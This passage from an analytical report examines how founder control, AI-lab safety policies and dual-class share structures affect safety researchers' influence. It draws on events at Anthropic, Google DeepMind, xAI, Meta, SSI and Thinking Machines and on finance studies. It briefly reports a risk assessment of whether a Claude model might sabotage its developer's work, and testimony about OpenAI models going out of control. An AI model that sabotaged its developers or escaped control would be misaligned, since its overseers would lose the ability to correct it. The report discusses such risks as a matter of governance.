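Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a California judge ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department believed the contract allowed. Anthropic said it disagreed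 and was considering further review.

This is good evidence that Amodei will accept a loss to keep a stated limit, though the size of the loss is less certain. Investors paid about 400 times the value of the contract for Anthropic's shares that November, so the company could afford to lose the contract. But Amodei could not have known in February how many other customers Anthropic would lose because of the label. Keeping the limit may also have helped Anthropic recruit, which would be consistent with his theory of competition on safety.

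The case provides less evidence about founder control. Anthropic's founders did not get 50.1% of the general vote until the company listed its shares nine months later, so Amodei held out against the Pentagon without that majority. The dispute was also about how a customer could use a finished model, and a chief executive who refused the Pentagon on that issue might still overrule a safety team that wanted to delay a release.

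### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic loosened a different commitment in the same month. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause the model's development and release. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. Anthropic has revised the RSP many times.

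| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six; widens the exception to cover rivals that lack equivalent safeguards |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the group of insiders that the current security standard must be able to stop |
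| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause; adds regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the LTBT request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |

Anthropic made some of the earlier changes just before the old rules would have constrained it. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Narrowing the promise may have been honest if no company could have kept the original, but it also made the standard easier for Anthropic to meet just before it first applied.

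On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, even though it had decided that the model had not crossed the old threshold.

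Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

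Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it better to drop a promise than to leave in place one the company would not honour. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. But they worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its word.

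The main loss for safety researchers is that their findings no longer have automatic consequences. Under the old policy, a team that found a model had crossed a threshold could point to a rule that called for safeguards or a pause. Under the new one, the company includes the finding in a Risk Report and explains why it decided to proceed. Executives therefore have less reason to resist an unwelcome finding, but the finding is also less likely to stop them.

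The new policy places some checks on executives. If they justify a release partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk other companies already create, the board and the LTBT must approve the report. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version, so a researcher can tell whether the company has misrepresented the evidence. Version 3.1 also makes clear that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should. That leaves the decision to the company's leaders, and their promise matters only if they still want to keep it when a pause would hurt the company.

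No available account describes an investor demanding these changes. Anthropic attributes them to competition, which the founders' votes cannot remove. The policy went through five versions in under five months, starting with Version 3.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current in early December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that by August the company had revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

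### Coxon's resignation and the autumn hearings

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and not on the safety teams. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that neither company immediately commented.

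Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his warning was aimed at both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence of pressure inside the company rather than of a particular failure.

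Hubinger's reply is more informative about the safety teams. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A senior researcher who can write this while employed there has considerable freedom to speak, but that doesn't mean he can slow the company down. Hubinger may also have more freedom than junior colleagues because he would be harder to replace.

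That scarcity gives some researchers power over their employers. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes elite researchers who criticise company decisions in public and push executives towards stronger safety measures. Rivals had offered some of the most sought-after researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Safety researchers whom no competitor is trying to hire do not have this leverage.

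Three former employees of AI companies testified before the New York City Council on 5 October. Jacob Coxon was the only one of the three who had worked at Anthropic. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to come, according to the Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, according to Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026). Kokotajlo had also spoken to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

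Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". He described his last work at Anthropic as an attempt to automate himself. His claim about code checking is the most useful part of his testimony because an outside evaluator with enough access could test it.

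In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) complained that OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate only one of several incidents in which OpenAI's models had gone out of control, and gave it six days on the premises. He also said the companies had not yet meaningfully slowed down, although their leaders supported doing so. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. He also said the company had taken first steps towards the laws he wanted, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

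Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified at the New York hearing. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they said their companies were intensely focused on safety. According to Gioino, they could not say how big the risk was.

### A founder inside Google

Turner's testimony shows how little a founder may be able to do without control. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014, and Google's founders hold the shares with extra votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Turner told the council that he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that put "no restrictions" on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner sent Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures.

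Hassabis passed Turner's terms to two senior policy executives, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it". Google signed the Pentagon contract in the meantime, and Turner resigned in June 2026. This is only Turner's side, and Hassabis may have agreed with the contract or thought the terms unworkable. The Pentagon wanted similar freedom from Anthropic, but Amodei could refuse because he ran an independent company, while Hassabis ran a division of Google, which could sign without waiting for his staff to finish their review.

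### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have strong control over their companies, and no mission-focused body like Anthropic's trust chooses their directors. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, but his company xAI has one of the weaker safety records on releases. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status and later became part of SpaceX.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. The company apologised and blamed a faulty update. A day after the incident, it launched a new model, Grok 4, without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this omission. Both worked for rivals, but anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.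 xAI published a summary of its tests about six weeks after the launch.

Grok caused another scandal in January 2026, when users of X got it to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. In both episodes, the company added or disclosed safeguards after a public outcry. The following month, a former employee told The Verge anonymously that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Musk responded on X that safety was everyone's job and that he did not want a powerless department meant to reassure outsiders.

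Musk's argument has some merit, since engineers can ignore a separate safety team. But if everyone is responsible for safety, nobody may have the time or authority to stop a launch. The missing safety report and the late restrictions are stronger evidence than the anonymous quotation because they are public. They suggest that tests had little influence over when xAI released its products, but they do not show whether its researchers had objected.

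Meta closed its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information reported, and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said these employees would continue to work on the responsible development and use of AI, but they no longer had a separate team whose manager wasn't responsible for launching products.

In February 2025, Meta published a policy under which it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. Three months later, NPR reported that the company planned to let software approve up to 90% of its assessments of risks to users. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. In August, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine,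 called the examples mistaken and removed them.

Meta's lawyers, engineers and policy staff had approved those rules, according to Reuters, so a review process existed but failed. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from shareholders who might have wanted quicker profits, but Meta still reorganised its safety staff and tried to speed up its reviews. The most likely pressure behind these changes was competition for users and researchers. These episodes mostly concern the safety of consumer products, so they reveal less about Meta's research on controlling advanced AI.

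### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to build a safe superintelligent AI as their only product, which they said would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months, although it had nothing to sell. This suggests that investors don't always demand products quickly, but few founders have Sutskever's reputation.

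A competitor disrupted SSI before its investors did. In 2025, according to CNBC, Meta tried to buy the company and Sutskever refused. Meta then hired Gross, SSI's chief executive, and Sutskever took over the job. He said the company still had the computing power and people it needed. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before it reached superintelligence, partly because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI. That would change the original plan, but his stated reasons were not financial.

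SSI had published no detailed account of its safety research by the end of 2025. Secrecy can prevent competitors from copying dangerous methods, but outsiders also cannot tell whether the company is doing the work it raised money to do.

When Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab launched in February 2025, it said it would help outside alignment researchers by sharing code, data and descriptions of how its models should behave. One co-founder, Lilian Weng, had led work on safety systems at OpenAI. The company's early research included a way to make a model give the same output every time it receives the same input. This helps people verify test results, though it is also useful to customers.

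Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in July 2025. That October it released its first product, Tinker, which lets customers adapt existing models to their own purposes. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta the same month. In January 2026 Murati parted with Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and OpenAI hired him and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Murati's unusually powerful vote on the board did not enable her to keep them. There is no public evidence that these departures reduced safety work, or that investors forced the company to release Tinker.

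### When a safety startup needs a product

A product can change a research company without anyone cancelling the research. Suppose a startup has 12 safety researchers and little money, so it builds a tool to sell. Over two years, it hires 20 people to support customers and add features. Safety researchers now make up 37.5% of the staff, although none has lost a job. The founders spend their days on sales, and the researchers spend some of theirs fixing the tool. New investors judge the company by its revenue, so the next hires probably work on the product too.

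The research may also change. A researcher who studies how models represent ideas might switch to investigating why a customer's model gives wrong answers. Both are interpretability research, but only the second has an obvious buyer. A founder who puts off creating an independent board until the product succeeds may find it harder later, when investors and employees have more to lose.

Few examples are well documented. Conjecture, founded in London in 2022 to do alignment research, soon developed a transcription tool called Verbalize and moved away from much of its early interpretability work towards a different approach to building controllable AI. Its founders had planned from the beginning to support the research by selling products, and researchers can change direction because an idea has failed, so this is not clear evidence that the pursuit of income displaced safety research.

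Other startups can sell the safety research itself. Goodfire, founded in 2024, offers tools for understanding and adjusting the inner workings of AI models. Companies founded on formal verification could do the same, because makers of chips and aircraft already pay for mathematical proofs that their designs work. In none of the better-known cases did a company begin by verifying AI systems and then abandon proofs for a general product.

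Anthropic is the largest example of a company that began with safety research and turned to general products. Revenue from Claude pays for research on models that a small laboratory could not afford to train. Earning that revenue requires Anthropic to keep customers, buy more computing power and stay close to its rivals. The company gave the need to stay close to its rivals as its reason for dropping the pause.

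### Comparing the companies

| Company and events | Who held control | Pressure | Part of influence that changed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Altman in practice, with support from staff and Microsoft | Products competing for processors | Resources fell | Fair: sources agree, but many are anonymous |
| Anthropic, Pentagon dispute | Founders managed the company; investors and the trust also chose directors | Government demand for wider use | None directly; Amodei kept limits on use | Good on events, weak on researchers' role |
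| Anthropic, policy rewrite | Same as above | Rival developers | Say over releases weakened; reporting improved | Good: published policies and reasons |
| Google DeepMind, Pentagon contract | Alphabet, whose founders have extra votes | Government contract | Objector had no effective say | Limited: mainly Turner's account |
| xAI, 2025–26 | Musk | Rapid launches | Tests apparently had little say over releases | Good on releases, weak on internal decisions |
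| Meta, 2023–25 | Zuckerberg | Competition and faster reviews | Separate team closed; some human review at risk | Fair: press reports, partly confirmed by Meta |
| SSI, 2024–25 | Founders; exact votes undisclosed | Rival hired its chief executive | Unknown | Weak: little published research |
| Thinking Machines, 2025–26 | Murati | Rivals hired senior staff | Unknown | Good on departures, weak on safety work |
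| Conjecture, from 2022 | Founders | Need for income | Research changed direction | Weak: reasons hard to separate |

The table cannot establish whether founder control helps or harms safety research. These companies attracted attention because they were large, had famous founders or lost staff publicly. The table is less likely to include a founder who quietly gave a safety team everything it asked for, or one who denied resources to a team whose members never spoke to the press.

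The companies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of founder control. Anthropic has a trust, founders with a stated interest in safety, and employees who chose it partly for that reason. If it treats safety researchers better than xAI does, any of these could be the cause. Competition affected nearly all the companies, so some of the changes might have happened under any form of control.

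Comparing Anthropic before and after November 2026 would remove some of these differences, because the founders gained their extra votes while many of the people and policies stayed the same. But Anthropic also went public that month, so if its safety teams gain or lose influence in the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from the founders' votes and how much from the stock market.

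## Statistical studies of founder control and unequal voting shares

Larger samples can help isolate the effect of founder control, and finance researchers have compared thousands of companies of other kinds. Their studies measure company value, inventions, or how long chief executives stay in the job, so applying the results to safety research requires a further inference.

### Startups whose founders keep control

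Lew Cirne founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997 and soon gave investors three of its five board seats. The board then replaced him as chief executive with Richard Williams, who sold the company for $375 million in 2006. Cirne admitted that he could not have done as well, but at his next company, New Relic, he made sure to keep control of the board and remain chief executive.

Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested whether other founders face the same trade-off, using surveys of 6,130 American technology and life-science startups from 2005 to 2012. Each company got one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if founders and other insiders held most of the board seats. Companies with one point fewer were worth 17.1–22.0% more at their latest funding round. Wasserman describes those percentages as the loss from each extra point, but the coefficients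 imply a slightly smaller loss of about 15–18% (e^−0.158 ≈ 0.85 and e^−0.199 ≈ 0.82).

The smaller estimate comes from following the same companies over several surveys, which removes the effect of anything permanent, such as the quality of the original idea, but not the effect of events. For example, a startup that signs its first big customer becomes more valuable and also attracts venture capitalists, who ask for board seats. The customer would then explain both the higher value and the founder's loss of control. Also, only 10–20% of the companies invited each year answered the survey.

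Wasserman found no significant trade-off in companies up to two years old, but a clear one from the third year onwards. The trade-off was about as strong in industries that need a lot of capital as in those that need little. AI needs a lot of capital, but the finding may not apply to large AI companies, because the median company in the sample had 26 employees and had raised $7 million.

Founders can keep control because investors are competing to fund them or because no investor wants to fund them. Ewens and Malenko show that bargaining power strongly affects control, since founders kept more board seats where venture capital was plentiful and where companies were easier to sell. In a comparison with other startups, the founder-controlled group therefore includes some of the companies investors want most and some they want least.

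Founders usually lose control of the board in stages. When founder control ended from one year to the next, control became shared 71% of the time, and when shared control ended, investors took over more than 85% of the time. Founders' shrinking ownership explains only part of this shift. Independent directors were 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote after the first funding round if one of the investors had a record of replacing chief executives. Both sides seem to have expected conflict and chosen independent directors to settle it. A safety team at a young company might find those directors easier to persuade than either the founder or the investors.

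Ewens and Malenko counted board seats, so their data don't show how directors voted or whether they ever disagreed. But their counts are more reliable than older ones. A standard commercial database left out so many executives that using it led to a different conclusion about who controlled the board in 49% of cases.

### How often founders lose the top job

Aran and Pollman offer case histories of founders with strong voting rights who were forced out, but do not estimate how often this happens, which they say is hard to measure. Travis Kalanick held most of the votes at Uber when investors with about 40% persuaded him to resign in 2017. Parker Conrad controlled three of the four board seats at Zenefits, a human-resources software company, but resigned after admitting that he had written software to get around insurance licensing rules.

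John Foley of the exercise company Peloton had nearly 40% of the votes, and two co-founders had another 18%. In 2022 a hedge fund focused its campaign on persuading Foley himself to leave. He had also borrowed against his Peloton shares, which fell to about a tenth of their earlier value, and his bank repeatedly asked for more collateral. Foley denied that this was the main reason he left. The case suggests that even a founder with enough votes to keep control could be vulnerable if delaying a product for safety brought down the share price.

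These cases can't provide a rate, because Aran and Pollman chose them for how they ended. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) comes closer to providing one, with data on 3,290 companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025. Among companies still listed seven years later, 75% of founders who were chief executive when a dual-class company listed still had the job, compared with 67% at companies with one class of shares. For technology companies, the figures were 84% and 77%.

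That looks like a modest advantage for founders with extra votes, but it leaves out companies that failed or were sold. Adams and Ferreira also timed the departures they could observe, and founders left after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4 years at the others. This measure has the opposite problem, since it omits founders who never left. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives last longer at dual-class companies. The boards also looked similar in size, share of directors from outside management and average age.

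A study of 1990s listings by Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter, which Adams and Ferreira review, found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives slightly less often than single-class companies and were less likely to do so in response to poor profits. But a 2025 study of venture-backed companies by Aran, Brian Broughman and Pollman found that chief executive turnover did respond to performance. The companies in the 2025 study are more like AI startups.

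A 75% chance of lasting seven years implies a yearly risk of about 4%, and a 67% chance implies about 5.6%. Both are lower than the 10% used in the earlier calculation of how long a protector might last. But a founder who stays can still stop protecting a safety team if the founder's priorities change. A founder can also step down as chief executive and keep the votes, as Matthew Salzberg did for several years at the meal-kit company Blue Apron.

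### More companies list with unequal votes

Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard count of American listings. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that 37 of the 90 operating companies that listed in 2025 (41%) had more than one class of shares, as did 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average for all companies since 1980 is about 10%.

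Estimates of the share of IPOs with dual-class stock vary with the companies included. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) put it at almost 30% for 2017–2019, while Ritter's yearly figures give about 24%. Every estimate shows a large rise. Adams and Ferreira found that most of the rise came from companies backed by venture capital, whose investors had once been the least likely to accept unequal votes.

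Ritter also calculated investors' returns over the three years after a listing, starting from the first day's closing price. The last column compares each company's return with that of a company similar in size and in price relative to book value.

| Companies listed 1980–2024 | Number | Average three-year return | Difference from similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one class | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
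| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other industries, more than one class | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other industries, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

Founder control looks advantageous in the technology figures, which Lichtenberg cited when reporting on Anthropic's listing, but the advantage almost disappears outside technology.

Much of the technology gap could come from timing. By Ritter's yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class technology companies listed between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. A larger share of the single-class companies listed in 1999 and 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble. Comparing companies of similar size and price removes some but not all of this difference. A fairer test would compare technology companies that listed in the same year.

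Returns are also a poor measure of what control does to a company, because investors can allow for it in the price. Suppose a company would be worth $10 billion with equal votes, but investors expect its founder's control to reduce its value by $1 billion, so they pay $9 billion. If they are right, they earn a normal return, even though control has made the company less valuable. They earn more than normal only if the founder does better than they expected. Smart and colleagues found this pattern among dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s. These companies listed at lower prices relative to their earnings, but their shares did not go on to earn unusually low returns.

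### Strong companies can demand control

Founders with good prospects are better placed to insist on extra votes, so their companies may do well for reasons unrelated to control. Suppose 20 of 100 startups are worth $2 billion each and the other 80 are worth $1 billion each. Investors let 15 founders from each group keep control. The 30 founder-controlled companies are then worth $1.5 billion on average, and the other 70 about $1.07 billion. The founder-controlled companies are worth 40% more on average, even though control has no effect on value in this example.

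According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Dhruv Aggarwal and colleagues tied the rise in dual-class listings to founders' growing bargaining power. Field and Lowry examined how shareholders voted and which kinds of company went public, and concluded that dual-class shares mostly protect managers' private benefits, especially when managers have many more votes than their ownership would give them. Both explanations could be right if founders want extra votes to protect their private benefits and those with more bargaining power are more likely to get them.

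### Votes and ownership

When SpaceX listed in June 2026, Elon Musk owned about 42% of the company and held more than 80% of the votes. Economists call the 42% his cash-flow rights, meaning his share of the company's profits and value. Several studies examine what happens as the gap between cash-flow rights and voting rights grows. Adams and Ferreira review the two best-known studies.

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. The study measured value by Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Among these companies, q was higher where insiders held more of the cash-flow rights and lower where they held more of the votes.

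To correct for selection, Gompers and colleagues looked for facts that might explain why a company had dual-class shares but would not otherwise affect its value, such as whether the company bore a person's name. With this correction, the link between votes and value almost vanished, while the link between ownership and value mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that using the company's name works, since a person's name often means that a founder or founding family is still involved, which could affect value directly. The ownership result is also uncertain because the chosen facts predicted insiders' ownership only weakly. The companies were typically family and media businesses rather than young technology firms.

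Masulis, Wang and Xie studied how insiders used their power at 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. They divided insiders' percentage of the votes by their percentage of the cash-flow rights. Where this ratio was high, chief executives earned more, investors reacted worse to acquisitions, and an extra dollar of company cash or a large investment project added less to the share price. These results fit the theory that controllers with small stakes serve their own interests.

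But the ratio of insiders' voting share to their ownership share can rise either because they gain votes or because they own less. If insiders have 60% of the votes and their ownership falls from 40% to 20%, the ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3 although their voting power hasn't changed. The results could therefore reflect low ownership rather than excess votes. Masulis and colleagues compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones but did not try to correct for unrecorded differences between them.

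Together, the two studies give more reason to worry about a founder's shrinking stake than about the founder's voting power. The stakes of Anthropic's founders will shrink if they give away most of their shares as pledged, but these samples offer little evidence about founders who give up wealth on purpose.

### As companies grow older

An average across all dual-class companies can hide an early benefit and a later harm. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, looked for this pattern in American companies between 1980 and 2019. They paired dual-class companies with single-class ones that were similar in characteristics such as size and industry.

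At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies had a Tobin's q 14% higher than their matches. The advantage then faded, and after about seven to nine years they were worth less than comparable companies. The early premium was larger where a founder still helped run the company, particularly if that founder was younger than most. Over time, insiders tended to sell shares while keeping their votes, and value fell sharply in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity widened.

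Matching can account only for differences that researchers have recorded. Investors who met a founder before the listing may have seen talent that no database captures, and they may have accepted unequal votes in order to invest. The founder's advantage would then fade as rivals caught up, whatever the voting rules. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results also fit this explanation. They checked whether dual-class companies grew faster than single-class companies after listing and found no difference in sales growth.

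Another approach is to study companies that change their share structure. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) uses data on American companies from 1971 to 2022. About 230 switched from one class of shares to two, and about 350 merged two classes into one. The researchers compared each group with companies that kept their existing structure.

For example, suppose average q rises from 1.50 to 1.80 at companies that adopt two share classes, and from 1.50 to 1.59 at similar companies with one class. The estimated effect of switching is the difference between the two gains, 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. The starting values are invented, but Kim and colleagues did find an increase of 0.21 in the year of the switch, which had essentially disappeared ten years later.

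The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had switched. Kim and colleagues found that the groups had moved in parallel in the preceding years. The researchers also got a similar result from the early 1980s, when the New York Stock Exchange and its competitors had different rules on dual-class shares. These findings make selection less likely, but a founder could still have chosen to switch just before an improvement that only insiders could foresee.

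Investors seem to agree that control suits younger companies. When a company up to 12 years old announced a switch to two classes of shares, its share price rose 2.9% more than expected. For older companies, the reaction was 3.5 percentage points lower, a slight fall relative to expectations.

Companies that switch to unequal voting shares may have little in common with an AI startup whose founders had control from the beginning. Adams and Ferreira describe 142 switches between 1978 and 1998 in which the main shareholders, often founding families, already owned 47% of the company on average. For many of them, the switch secured control they already had.

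### Patents after a change of control

Kim and colleagues also provide the most useful evidence on innovation. Companies that adopted dual-class shares later produced more patents than companies that did not, and this increase outlasted the gain in market value. Companies that gave up dual-class shares produced fewer. Both effects were concentrated in industries where investments tend to be useful only to the company that makes them.

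The proposed explanation is that founders work harder on projects only their own company can use if they know shareholders can't dismiss them once the work is done. This supports the argument that control protects a founder's long-term plans, since patents should have fallen if founders had merely used their votes to avoid effort.

An earlier version of the research, a 2019 paper by Kim and Michaely, was less favourable to dual-class companies. Cremers and colleagues describe it as evidence that these companies became less innovative as they matured, compared with single-class companies. The new paper, which replaces it, follows companies that changed their share structure. The conclusion evidently depends a good deal on which companies researchers compare.

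Patents are also an awkward measure for AI. A company may patent a method for training a more powerful model, but it probably won't patent a test showing that the model is too dangerous to release. An AI company's patents could therefore rise because its founder was protecting long-term research, even if none of that research concerned safety.

### From company value to safety research

Suppose two AI companies have equally good models. One delays its release for three months to finish safety tests, and the other dismisses its testers and releases immediately. The second company gains customers and is worth more for the next five years. A study of market value would rate the second company's governance as better unless an accident cost that company enough money before the study ended to change the result.

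This makes it hard to tell which side of the debate some of the findings support. The startups in Wasserman's study may be worth less under their founders because the founders manage badly or because they refuse to drop unprofitable work. Masulis and colleagues found that investors valued cash less when it was held by companies whose insiders had excess votes. Investors would do that whether they expected the insiders to spend the cash on private jets or on safety research that brought in no revenue.

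Kim and colleagues found that when sales growth was weak, established dual-class companies adjusted their investment to new opportunities less than single-class companies did. They interpret this as a sign that founders with secure control keep funding what they have already built, even when shareholders would prefer them to stop. A founder who had built up a safety team might protect it in the same way during a bad year. But a founder more attached to an expensive new model would protect the model, and the savings might have to come from the safety team.

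None of these studies was designed to measure harm to customers, workers, the environment or the public, so they can't establish whether founders freed from shareholders' pressure use that freedom for anyone else's benefit. They also didn't measure researchers' resources, job security or influence over releases. Too few companies build the most capable AI models to repeat the studies on them with those measures.

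Some findings still apply to safety teams, because they concern founders rather than profits. Extra votes do not guarantee that a founder will remain chief executive, so a safety team that relies on the founder needs some other protection. The studies of ageing companies also give some reason to expect that a founder's protection of the team becomes less dependable with time, as in the earlier calculation.

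### Control that expires

The decline with age is the best statistical argument for sunset clauses, which end founders' extra votes after a set time or event. Cremers and colleagues favour a clause under which the extra votes lapse seven years after listing unless shareholders other than the founder vote to extend them. Dual-class companies begin to trade at a discount at roughly that age. They doubt that founders will give up their extra votes without such a clause, since only about 20% of dual-class companies merged their share classes within ten years.

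Evidence on how ending unequal voting rights affects company value is mixed. Lauterbach and Pajuste found that value rose significantly after companies chose to merge their share classes. Kim and colleagues found that it fell at first and later recovered, and that the initial fall occurred only at companies without a sunset clause. They suggest that founders who know their control will end put less into the company from the start, so there is less to lose when the date arrives. Alternatively, investors may have already adjusted the share price because they had known about the clause for years.

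If Kim and colleagues are right, a sunset clause could discourage the slow, specialised work that founder control is supposed to protect. A founder might hesitate to start a ten-year safety programme that new management could cancel in the seventh year. Aran and Pollman add that founders often leave under pressure well before the clause would take effect.

Who votes on extending founder control matters more for an AI company than it does in these studies. Public shareholders lose money when a product is delayed, so if the decision were theirs, they could remove a founder for having supported the safety team. The case for reviewing control after some years doesn't depend on shareholders doing the review. Trustees could do it if they had no financial stake and were independent of the founder.

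Seven years may also be the wrong interval. It is based on when market value declines, and it would put Anthropic's first review in November 2033. An earlier review would better fit Paul Christiano's concern about losing control of AI within one to three years, but it would give founders less time to carry out a long-term plan.

Founder control can end after a specified event instead of on a fixed date. Anthropic's founders lose their special share when too few of them remain, which prevents one or two remaining founders from holding control but doesn't protect against a change in what the founders want. Other proposals would end a founder's extra votes when their ownership falls below a certain level. This fits the evidence on small stakes, but at Anthropic it could penalise the founders for giving their shares to charity.

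## Studies of benefit corporations and mission drift

A purpose written into a company's charter can outlast the founder who put it there. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors would still have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit even if every founder left. Whether this duty would help a safety team depends on who can enforce it and how easily shareholders can vote to remove it.

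### What the law requires

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, which directors must balance against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* doesn't set how much weight each should get, so a board could meet the balancing requirement whether it gave safety research 2% of the company's computing power or 30%.

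Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflicting interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict, so a founder with billions of dollars in stock can vote on whether to delay a lucrative release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the liability rules do not treat a failure to balance the three interests as bad faith if the director has no conflict, so directors at most companies pay no damages for it.

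At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. It could report the share of computing power that safety researchers received, or count their published papers, which is less informative. The public has no right to see the statement unless the company's charter or bylaws provide for it.

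Employees and the public ordinarily can't enforce the public benefit provisions, because directors owe them no duty under those provisions. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing requirement, although at a listed company $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, 2% of the company was worth about $28 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares.

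Safety researchers who own enough stock could therefore sue as shareholders, alone or with colleagues. But the lawsuit would probably fail if the directors had listened to both the safety team and the finance department before cutting the safety budget. Weiss adds that startups can protect directors by having investors promise in advance not to sue.

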